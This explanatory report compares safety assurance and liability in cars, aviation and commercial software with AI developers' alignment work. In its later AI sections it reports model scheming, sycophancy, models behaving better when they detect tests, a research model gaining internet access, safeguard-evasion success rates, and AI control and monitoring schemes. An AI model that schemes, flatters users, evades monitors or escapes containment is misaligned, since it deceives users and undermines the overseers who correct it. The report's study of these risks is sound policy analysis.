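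- S, from 1 to 3, for how severe the injuries could be
- E, from 1 to 4, for how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters
- C, from 1 to 3, for how hard it would be for the driver to stay in control

The standard assigns levels using a table that is equivalent to adding the scores. A total of 10 gives level D, the most demanding, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total requires only ordinary quality management.

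Suppose a fault could make a car accelerate in traffic. The hazard scores 3 for severity if the crash could kill, 4 for exposure if the situation is common, and 3 for controllability if few drivers could cope. The total is 10, which means level D. If the engineers assume instead that almost any driver would brake in time, the controllability score falls to 1 and the hazard drops to level B. Boeing made a similar assumption about pilots when it classified the failure of MCAS on the 737 MAX.

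At level D, ISO 26262 highly recommends the coverage rule that applies to level A airliner software. It recommends formal verification at levels C and D but does not require it. The assessor of a level D system must be independent of the department that built it, but can work for the same company. In 2014, NHTSA's *Request for Comment on Automotive Electronic Control Systems Safety and Security* examined whether car electronics needed federal safety standards, but the agency has not made ISO 26262 compulsory.

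### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

A contract can make the standard compulsory for a supplier. If a carmaker orders a braking computer built to level D, a supplier that can't produce the evidence loses the order. Koopman told the Oklahoma court that a carmaker must make sure the software it buys is safe. It can check the code itself, demand the supplier's records or rely on an independent audit. He said Toyota couldn't check Denso's code and had no outside certificate for it.

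Courts can also give force to a standard by using it to measure due care. The standard lists precautions that specialists have already accepted, so a court does not have to draw up its own list. Suits against chatbot makers also raise the question of what a careful developer would have done.

In the Bookout case, the judge let Koopman discuss MISRA and IEC 61508, which both existed before Toyota built the car. She would not let him use ISO 26262 unless the plaintiffs showed that Toyota had known about the drafts. Their lawyers said Toyota had sat on the committee that wrote the standard, and they offered a Japanese document from 2005 as proof, but then decided the point was not worth a delay. If they had succeeded, Toyota's part in writing the standard would have helped them use it against the company. That risk could discourage firms from joining such committees.

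Following a standard also helps a defendant, though American courts do not generally treat it as a complete defence. A firm that expects courts to accept compliance as sufficient has little reason to do more than the standard requires.

### Tesla's Autopilot

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. He bent down to look for his phone, drove through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have done more to keep drivers attentive and to stop them from using Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for.

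In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla owed $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

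Tesla appealed, and the case was still pending in July 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, urged the appeals court to reject any duty to adopt "non-standard" safety features. If the court agrees, a carmaker could defend a design by showing that its rivals were no safer, and liability would do little to make the whole industry safer. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the court to throw out the verdict, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $128 million.

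The Tesla and Bookout verdicts each came about six years after the crash. Liability can influence a company earlier if its managers expect to be sued, but a verdict that late offers little guidance on software the company has since rewritten.

### Older aircraft without liability

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most suits against the makers of small aircraft once a plane was 18 years old, so it offers a rare chance to see what happens when liability ends. Before then, manufacturers had faced claims over planes built decades earlier, and Cessna and Beech had stopped making light aircraft because of the cost.

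Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003. They compared aircraft on either side of the age limit, before and after the law, controlling for age, model and year of manufacture. The accident rate fell by about 11% when liability ended, from roughly 7.4 to 6.6 a year per 1,000 aircraft. The fall was almost the same when they included only aircraft that turned 18 after the law passed. When they reran the analysis as if the law had begun in 1987, the effect disappeared. The published version put the fall at 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's 2013 Marginal Revolution blog post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*.

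The proposed explanation is moral hazard among owners and pilots. Once they could no longer recover damages from the manufacturer, they had more reason to avoid accidents. They flew much less at night, and in a sample of accidents blamed on weather, more of them had worn seat belts and filed flight plans. The reduction seems to have come from minor accidents, with no significant change in serious ones, which pilots already had strong reason to avoid.

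The study doesn't show that manufacturers are just as careful without liability. They had designed these planes at least 18 years earlier, when they could still be sued, so the law could not change the designs. They also remained liable for new planes for the first 18 years. Helland and Tabarrok chose this setting because it held the manufacturers' efforts fixed, and they warn against applying the result to products whose users know less about the risks.

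Liability may have made flying more dangerous by raising the price of new planes. In *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, Nelson and Drews (2008) attribute a 90% fall in sales to a 775% rise in liability costs between 1976 and 1986. Owners kept older planes, and Nelson and Drews estimate that this raised the accident rate by 25 to 35%. Recessions in the early 1980s may explain part of the fall in sales, so the estimate could be too high.

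Both studies concern people who choose to fly and can take precautions. Benavides was standing beside a parked car, so no change in her right to sue Tesla would have protected her by making her more careful.

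## Commercial software: an industry that declined heavy assurance

People hurt in a crash can sue the carmaker. Most software failures cost money but injure nobody, and software companies have largely avoided paying for those losses. *Role, cost, and complexity of software in the real-world* (Bernardi, Francalanza et al., 2025) argues that the cost of software failures justifies formal verification. That may be true for the economy as a whole, but software companies bear little of that cost.

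### Who pays for a defect

Software sellers protect themselves mainly through the licence. In *Appliances and Software*, Berry (2000) compared the terms of programs and household appliances he had recently bought. Hoover promised to repair any original defect in a vacuum cleaner for a year. Adobe promised that for 90 days its drawing program, Illustrator, would perform "substantially" as its documentation described. If it didn't, Adobe could choose to refund the price or supply another copy, which would presumably have the same fault. The licence disclaimed any warranty that the program was fit for a particular purpose, and any liability for lost profits. Berry's copy froze whenever he started it, though he accepted that Windows might have been to blame.

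Users of free software have even less legal recourse. The New Republic's *The Sad State of Software Liability Law* (2013) explains that courts will not enforce a contract claim if the user gave nothing in return for the program.

Someone outside the contract can sue for negligence, but courts are reluctant to make firms pay strangers for purely financial losses. If a faulty update stopped an airline's check-in computers, the airport's cafés might lose customers and a passenger might miss a business deal. A café that sued the software company would probably lose, because nobody was injured and no property was damaged. According to Lawfare, a site about law and security, courts take this view largely because financial losses spread easily to distant third parties. The exceptions, such as professional malpractice, usually involve a duty to a particular client.

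Buyers have mostly put up with these terms. They install patches, and Berry complained that they even pay for upgrades that mostly correct faults in the version they already bought. Lawfare's *Bad Code* (2013) argues that governments can't rely on users to demand better code, because most users are careless about security themselves.

### Missing warranties and the race to market

Berry thought the lack of warranties and liability explained why programmers neglect formal methods. Civil and electrical engineers routinely check their designs mathematically because a failure can expose their employers to refunds, lawsuits and punitive damages. Berry expected courts to hold software companies to a professional standard of care if the companies lost their disclaimers. For some life-critical systems, he thought that standard would probably include formal methods such as model checking, and possibly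 formal verification.

A court might even expect a firm to use a method that its competitors had not yet adopted. Berry cites the *T. J. Hooper*, a tugboat whose operators were liable for storm losses because it carried no radio for weather reports, although most boats had none. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants the court in the Tesla appeal to reject such reasoning.

Berry's evidence was eight purchases, and he admitted he was speculating about the effect of a change in the law. Toyota's history suggests he expected too much from such a change, since the company faced product liability suits and still wrote its throttle software without mathematical specifications.

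Cash machines are better evidence that liability affects security. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) reports that American banks suffered much less fraud while spending less on security, because they spent more effectively. Liability improved their choice of precautions without making them buy the most expensive ones.

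Anderson mainly attributes insecure software to the market. A program becomes more valuable as more people use it, and customers who have invested in it find it expensive to leave. One company, often an early entrant, therefore tends to win most of the market. Anderson sums up the resulting strategy as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and considers it perfectly rational. Security can even make a new operating system less attractive, because it creates extra work for the outside developers whose applications attract users.

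Buyers could still reward a careful seller if they could recognise one. Anderson uses the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market in which half the cars are worth $3,000 and half $1,000, but only the sellers know which are which. Buyers will pay no more than the average, $2,000, so the owners of good cars withdraw them and the price falls to $1,000. A software company that spends heavily on security has the same problem as the owner of a good car, because buyers can't tell that its product is more secure.

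Buyers could in principle use certificates to identify secure products. But under the Common Criteria, the international scheme that replaced the Orange Book, the vendor chooses and pays the evaluator. Anderson argues that this encourages vendors to look for the most lenient evaluator. He also says the scheme failed in all of the half-dozen or so disputed cases he had worked on.

### The case for patching

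Software companies also had good reasons not to prove their code correct. Intel had to replace faulty chips, but a software company can send a fix to every customer at almost no cost. If most bugs are minor and customers report them, finding them after release is often cheaper than proving beforehand that none exist.

Commercial programs also change constantly, and their proofs have to change with them. *The HACMS program* (2017), about a US military research programme on formal methods, lists 480,000 lines of proof for the 10,000 lines of code in seL4, the verified operating system kernel. Another verified system it lists needed only about nine lines of proof per line of code. Even at that rate, a company that adds features every month would spend much of its time repairing proofs.

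Cheaper methods can achieve much of the same quality. Wayne points to Cleanroom, which relies on thorough documentation and code review. Done properly, it leaves fewer than one bug per 1,000 lines, and teams that use it deliver at least as quickly as others. Wayne also says slightly better testing would have prevented the vast majority of outages in distributed systems, in which many computers work together.

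Practitioners give similar reasons for not using formal methods. *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (2018), a survey of professionals in Europe and North America, reviews earlier studies that identified high entry costs, poor tools and a lack of training as obstacles. Its own respondents were fairly positive about the usefulness of formal methods but found them hard to use.

People who have adopted a tool tend to be more positive. *Reality Check on Formal Methods in Industry* (Chiari, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with seven practitioners at companies including Philips and the chip-equipment maker ASML. All used Dezyne, which checks a model of a program and then generates the code from it. The practitioners reported little disruption to their work but found complex algorithms hard to express. Companies that found the tool unsuitable would not have been in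 the sample, and one author works for Dezyne's maker.

Patching works much less well against people who are looking for bugs to exploit. Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing on average to appear. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours, 10,000 times as long, will find about 10,000 bugs, or 1% of the total, and so has only about a 1% chance of having found the attacker's bug. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, but his assumptions lead to the lower figures.)

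### Microsoft after the worms of 2001

In the summer and autumn of 2001, the worms Code Red and Nimda spread by themselves through flaws in Microsoft's software. The research firm Gartner advised companies hit by both to look for alternatives to Microsoft's web server. In January 2002 Bill Gates wrote to all staff that when they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, they should choose security.

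The next month Microsoft stopped most development of Windows so that about 8,500 people could take security training and review existing code. The work took about two months, twice as long as planned, and reportedly cost $100 million. In his textbook *Security Engineering*, Anderson dates the halt to 2003 and attributes it to customers' annoyance. By then Microsoft had won the market for desktop operating systems, so it had less to lose by slowing down.

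In 2004, after more worm attacks, Microsoft required most of its products to follow a set of practices called the Security Development Lifecycle. Developers list the ways someone might attack a design, avoid programming functions known to be dangerous, and run tools that search the code for common errors. Testers feed the program malformed data to see whether it fails. A security team then reviews the product and can delay its release. Steven Lipner, who had cancelled Digital's secure kernel in 1990, helped create the programme. The process added weeks or months of work to a product.

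Microsoft also found a commercial use for a narrow type of formal verification. Other companies write most of the drivers that connect Windows to printers, graphics cards and other devices. Drivers caused about 85% of reported Windows XP crashes, and users tended to blame Microsoft. Its researchers developed Static Driver Verifier, which checks whether a driver follows the rules for interacting with Windows. For example, a driver must not try to acquire a lock it already holds, because it could then wait forever.

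The tool first builds a simplified version of the driver that tracks only a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the driver holds the lock. It then explores every path through this version. If it finds a path that breaks the rule, it checks whether the real driver could follow that path. If not, the tool adds the facts needed to rule the path out and tries again. The process can end with a real error, a proof that the driver obeys the rule, or no answer in the time available. Obeying every rule does not guarantee that a driver works correctly; a printer driver, for example, could still print the wrong page.

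Anderson reports that exploitable vulnerabilities in Windows continued to become fewer and shorter-lived in later releases. But attackers improved too, and some of the new protection served other interests. He cites security researcher Peter Gutmann's observation that much more effort went into protecting premium video than into protecting users' credit card numbers.

Microsoft therefore adopted training, automated checks, internal review and regular patches. It has since used mathematical proof for some small components, including code that reads network data in its virtual-machine software. It never tried to prove Windows as a whole correct, and it kept its licence disclaimers.

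### Amazon checks its designs

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing and storage that it runs itself. A serious bug can bring down its service, force its engineers to work through the night and interrupt Amazon's online store. AWS engineers began using formal methods in 2011, although no regulator or customer required them.

They started with TLA+, a language for describing a system's design mathematically. A program called a model checker then explores every state the design can reach and checks whether any of them breaks a stated requirement, such as "the system never loses data it has confirmed". The number of possibilities grows quickly. Wayne calculates that three processes of four steps each can interleave in 34,650 ways, which becomes more than 4.3 million cases if each process can also start in any of five states. The checker covers them without anyone writing a proof, but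 it doesn't check whether the code follows the design.

Amazon's engineers reported in 2015 that seven teams had used TLA+ and that new users got useful results after two or three weeks. The TLA+ checker found a fault in the database service DynamoDB that could lose data after a particular sequence of 35 steps. Design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed it. Bernardi and colleagues quote the engineers' conclusion that formal methods find design bugs "that cannot be found through any other technique we know of".

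In a 2025 account, Marc Brooker and Ankush Desai of AWS describe a wider range of methods. Many teams now use P, a modelling language closer to ordinary programming. It helped engineers redesign the storage service S3 in 2020 so that anyone reading a file would always get the latest version. AWS also uses proof for some security-critical code, and tests much of the rest with simulation and deliberately caused failures.

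Formal methods also made some services faster. After checking that the change was safe, engineers working on the Aurora database cut the network round trips needed to commit a transaction across several machines from two to one and a half. Amazon's engineers, as quoted by Bernardi and colleagues, say such checks let cautious designers "be bolder in their protocol design choices without increasing risk". A company that can sell a faster service has a reason to pay for verification even if it doubts an accident will happen.

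Amazon's own staff reported all these results, and the company still had a major outage in October 2025. Two automated processes that managed DynamoDB's internet addresses interfered with each other and left the service in Virginia with no address. Many other AWS services that depended on it also failed. A model checker is good at finding such conflicts, but only in the parts of a system that engineers have modelled. AWS contracts generally limit compensation to credits on the customer's bill, so Amazon bears its own outage costs but little of its customers' losses.

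### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. Part of it is a driver that runs inside the core of Windows, where one error can crash the whole machine. Microsoft's certification programme had tested the driver, but not the data files about new threats that CrowdStrike frequently sent out.

On 19 July 2024 one of these files made the driver look for a 21st piece of input when the program supplied only 20. The driver read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's checking software had a bug that let the file through, and the company released the file everywhere at once instead of trying it on a few customers first.

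Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed. Parametrix, a company that models outages for insurers, put the direct losses of the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion and expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20% of that. A proof that the driver never read outside its permitted memory could have prevented the crash, and this requirement is easy to state. Testing the file on a few machines could also have prevented it, at almost no cost.

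Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights and sued CrowdStrike in Georgia. Delta puts the cost at $550 million, less $50 million saved on fuel, according to 2LT International News. CrowdStrike's lawyer told The Register that he expected any damages to be capped in the "single-digit millions", which would be less than 2% of Delta's $500 million net loss.

In May 2025 the judge dismissed some of the fraud claims but let Delta try to prove gross negligence, which Georgia courts generally do not allow a contract to excuse. According to Stempel of Reuters, the judge cited Delta's allegation that testing the update on one computer would have revealed the error. The case had not reached trial by June 2026, when CrowdStrike told investors that the two sides were still exchanging evidence.

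Other victims have recovered little from CrowdStrike. In June 2025 CrowdStrike announced that a federal court had dismissed a class action over disrupted air travel, because a law deregulating airlines bars state-law claims related to airline services. United Airlines turned to its own insurers. Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026) reports that seven insurers paid and that United sued the eighth for its $5 million share. That insurer replied that third parties had already compensated United in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* (2026).

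CrowdStrike reported in its filing for the quarter to April 2026 that it had kept a high proportion of its customers' business after the outage. It also reported legal costs and slower sales because of the outage, and it had given customers discounts, extra products and longer subscriptions. That August it announced a record quarterly increase of $333 million in annual subscription revenue, 51% more than it had added a year earlier. The company now releases such files in stages and lets customers delay them, sensible precautions that cost far less than heavyweight assurance.

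### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union has decided to regulate software security rather than leave it to licences and market pressure. Its Cyber Resilience Act became law in December 2024 and covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, wherever the maker is based. It generally excludes products with their own safety rules, such as cars and medical devices, and purely online services. A separate EU product liability directive covers compensation for victims.

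The reporting duties took effect first, on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send fuller details within 72 hours, and submit a final report within 14 days of having a fix. Similar duties apply to severe security incidents.

The main requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess security risks during design, ship products with safe default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, and keep a record of each product's software components. They must also provide security updates for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Authorities will be able to order an unsafe product off the market and fine a company up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

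The Act lets makers of most products assess their own compliance. Operating systems and antivirus programs need an outside assessment only if the maker does not follow recognised European standards, while firewalls always need one. The Act doesn't require formal verification, and a company could meet much of it with practices like those Microsoft made compulsory in 2004.

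## Which alignment work AI developers already pay for

Microsoft trained its developers and automated its checks when security flaws threatened its sales, but it never tried to prove Windows correct. Frontier AI developers also pay most readily for safety work that helps their business. Much of this work uses alignment techniques, methods for making an AI model pursue what its developers and users intend, or for checking whether it does. Some of these techniques make a model more useful, some keep it from embarrassing the company or helping criminals, and some mainly produce evidence about whether the model behaves as intended.

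*Alignment*, from Anthropic, describes one team that both designs the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, and tests whether the company's models stay honest and harmless. A company's total alignment spending would therefore not show how much it spends on assurance.

### Training that makes a model more useful

A newly trained language model only predicts how a text will continue, so it may respond to a question with more questions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to score answers as those people would. The developer then adjusts the main model to earn higher scores. If r is the score, the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is usually

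1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A lead of two points means that about 88% of people should prefer A.

This training takes little computing power for what it achieves. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that people preferred a small model trained this way to GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Training the full-sized model to follow instructions took about 2% of the computing power used in GPT-3's original training.

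Developers also write long documents about how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, and train the model to follow them. Businesses find it easier to build products on a predictable model, so this work also pays for itself.

Such training can also make a model safer. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation group, taught models to reason about written rules before acting. In their tests, this cut scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, from over 10% to under 1%. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a paper by the University of York safety engineering and law researchers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), reports these figures. It also notes that human feedback can make a model more sycophantic, because people tend to reward answers that please them. A company has less commercial reason to correct this if its customers enjoy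 the flattery.

### Filters against misuse

A developer can block dangerous requests and answers with a classifier, a separate AI model that reads both. Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on sample conversations that another model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden content.

Anthropic reported in early 2025 that the first version of its classifier system cut the success rate of attempts to get around Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4% in its tests, but raised the computing cost of running the model by 23.7%. In January 2026 Anthropic described a version that added only about 1%. In that version, a detector that needs little computing checks the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier.

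Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways past its filters. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set out to build an automated system that could match the combined findings of hundreds of these outsiders. It finished in October 2026, almost three months early.

Weak filters can delay sales. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

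Filters protect a developer from lawsuits, bad publicity and new regulation. But if someone used a model to make a biological weapon, people outside the company would suffer most of the harm. The developer may therefore stop improving its filters before the remaining risk is acceptable to them.

### Work that mainly produces evidence

Developers run alignment assessments before releasing a model. Researchers put the model in staged situations, such as one where it could cheat or switch off its own monitoring, and record what it does. A model that detects the test may behave better than it otherwise would.

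Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model to learn why it acts as it does. They hope to find goals that its behaviour does not reveal. Some of this research has commercial uses, such as the detector in Anthropic's cheaper classifier.

Outside evaluators check a developer's work and run their own tests. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the organisations that will examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company committed to giving embedded evaluators access much like an employee's and has since begun working with them.

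All this evidence can go into a safety case for training, using or releasing a model. Writing one forces the developer to state its assumptions and explain why its tests support its conclusion.

The developer has reasons both for and against paying for evidence. Faults cost less to fix when found early, and part of the work now helps the developer meet legal duties to publish safety frameworks, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in May. But if an assessment finds nothing wrong, customers get the same model, perhaps a little later. If the assessment finds a serious problem, the company may have to delay a product it has already spent heavily on.

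OpenAI made its best-known promise to fund such research in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team studying how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team broke up in May 2024. Fortune reported that month that OpenAI had never given it the promised share, and the pledge gave no outsider the power to enforce it.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

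In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons: a cyberattack involving OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety rules. According to Fortune (2026), those rules had committed OpenAI to pausing at that level, and the pause was its first in response to safety concerns.

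OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had concentrated on the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous. It began requiring monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that gave its more capable models access to tools, such as software that runs code. By October it was monitoring every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra.

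The system starts with small detectors that read the model's internal activity at each token, a fragment of text the model produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. After one of the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work.

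OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company will not bill customers for it. This 20% is much smaller than the share OpenAI pledged in 2023, because it applies only to monitored computing.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes how the company now contains models during research, and its frontier training no longer has live internet access. OpenAI said the pause hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

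In August, Anthropic argued that it did not need to follow OpenAI, because its safeguards prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). On 30 November, less than two weeks after its stock market debut, it announced its own delay. It had put off pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, by at least six weeks for its next model. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He added that no incident had prompted the decision (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026).

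Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But a delay that sets a company back against its competitors may do little to slow AI progress. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this one would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since Anthropic's other research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that figure is slightly too low. Lifland's group wants a much longer slowdown.

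Lifland expects more from another Anthropic experiment, in which the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. He estimates that if Anthropic continued this practice as AI took over more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

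Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining for six weeks. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining some models and moved its computers to later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another pointed to further sacrifices, including moving a significant number of researchers from improving models to alignment and safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes accepts a short-term loss to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice.

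Both companies also had business reasons for these steps. A rival that stole Anthropic's weights would get the company's most valuable asset without paying to train it. A model that broke out of OpenAI's research systems could damage those systems or get the company sued. Their spending is therefore weaker evidence that a developer would pay as much to prevent harm that fell only on strangers.

### The missing specification

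The engineers who proved the Paris train controls and Intel's arithmetic correct knew what they had to prove, but nobody has an accepted specification of aligned behaviour.

The developers' own behaviour documents come closest, but they use ordinary language and depend on judgement. For example, a rule might forbid a model from helping anyone make a biological weapon. An explanation of how a virus spreads could help a doctor or an attacker, and the attacker could ask for it in harmless-looking pieces. Proving that a model follows the rule would require a mathematical definition of "help" that worked in every possible conversation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes incidents that year partly to models' "motivated reasoning", which would be just as hard to define.

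Feakins and colleagues also expect formal methods to be hard to apply to general-purpose AI models because of the models' complexity, since people have long doubted whether these methods are practical for simpler software.

Certification also needs a specification, but AI has no established standards that engineers could use to work out detailed safety requirements. Feakins and colleagues consider this one of the biggest obstacles to safety cases for advanced AI.

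Researchers have not agreed on which harms to count. One influential proposal covers only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that has learned the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when it could do that much harm, and who would decide.

### Safety cases with weaker claims

OpenAI has adopted safety cases despite these problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said that new behaviour at each level of capability would make them hard to write as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved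 from research to staff use and another before release.

Feakins and colleagues support safety cases for AI but think AI researchers have adopted the term without enough of the method. Most of the AI safety cases they examined focus on release, when developers test a finished model and argue that it is safe because they found nothing dangerous. Aerospace engineers support their argument with careful decisions made throughout the design as well as with tests. AI developers might similarly explain what they did about weapons-related material in the training data.

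They also found gaps in the arguments. In one example, the developers cited evidence for a claim that a model posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but didn't explain how the evidence supported the claim. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise to confirm a decision already made. OpenAI's guidelines address part of their criticism because the guidelines apply during training as well as before release.

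Supporters can reply that a safety case need not prove that a model is aligned. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) asks developers to explain why a system is "safe enough", meaning that it poses no unacceptable risk. A developer might show that a model cannot cause a certain kind of harm. If an attack takes five steps and the model fails at two of them even with expert help, the developer can argue that the model could not carry out the attack alone.

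A developer can also assume that the model is trying to do harm and argue that restrictions and monitoring would stop it. Researchers call this approach AI control. A team can test these safeguards by instructing a model to get past them and counting how often they fail.

These claims are easier to specify than alignment. For example, a program must not send data outside its sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. The Pentagon's secure kernels were meant to enforce a similar separation. Engineers might be able to prove that a small, rarely changed sandbox meets this requirement, even though they could not prove anything comparable about the model inside.

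As models improve, developers can no longer argue that a model is safe because it lacks the skill to do serious harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded in September 2026 that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without human guidance at each step. OpenAI therefore can't argue that Astra is incapable of a serious cyberattack. It has to rely on the model's training and on control measures such as containment and monitoring, which it must keep paying for as long as it uses the model.

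### Which techniques need outside pressure

Developers would continue feedback training and written behaviour specifications even without outside pressure, because they would lose customers if their models ignored instructions. They would probably keep basic misuse filters too, now that a good one adds only about 1% to computing costs. Outside pressure matters more for the last and most expensive improvements to filters against biological weapons and other mass harm.

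Containment and monitoring protect the developer as well as the public, which helps explain why OpenAI and Anthropic have paid for them. But OpenAI expanded its monitoring only after a serious incident. A company that fell behind its rivals could also be tempted to cut a 20% cost, though that cost may fall, as it did for Anthropic's classifiers.

Interpretability research that produces cheap detectors can pay for itself. Long-term work on finding hidden goals is harder to justify commercially, because it has upfront costs and its benefits also go to rivals. Trout finds both problems in AI safety research generally.

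Outside pressure matters most for evidence that could stop a release, such as thorough alignment assessments, evaluations by outsiders who are free to publish bad results, and safety cases that someone other than the developer can reject. A developer may pay for all of these while the results are favourable, but it has a strong commercial reason to limit them once the results threaten a product.

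AI developers may find it harder to secure time for assurance than money. In September, Fortune (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be competing on safety while trying not to slow down so much that customers left. Their announced pauses have lasted weeks, whereas the Brazilian flight control software took 54 months to develop and certify. If leading developers are only a few months apart, one that spent even a quarter of those 54 months on assurance alone would probably fall behind the frontier.

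## Laws and release controls on frontier AI developers

Governments can demand the evidence that developers have the least commercial reason to produce. California and New York have passed laws that make large AI developers disclose their safety plans, but neither state can block an unsafe release. The US federal government has published no standard for releasing a model, but in June 2026 it forced Anthropic to take two models off the market. The European Union's rules fall between the state and federal approaches.

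| Regime | Covers | Developer must produce | Who checks | Largest fine | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, release reports, incident reports | Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | $1 million per violation | None |
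| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California, plus a statement of ownership | A new state office and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None on safety grounds |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Evaluations, risk assessments, incident reports, security measures | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No prior approval, but the Commission can order a withdrawal |
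| US Executive Order 14409 | Models with advanced hacking ability | Early access for the government, if the developer agrees | Federal agencies | None | None in the order; officials have used export controls instead |

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines such a risk as a foreseeable chance that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The harm must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without real supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

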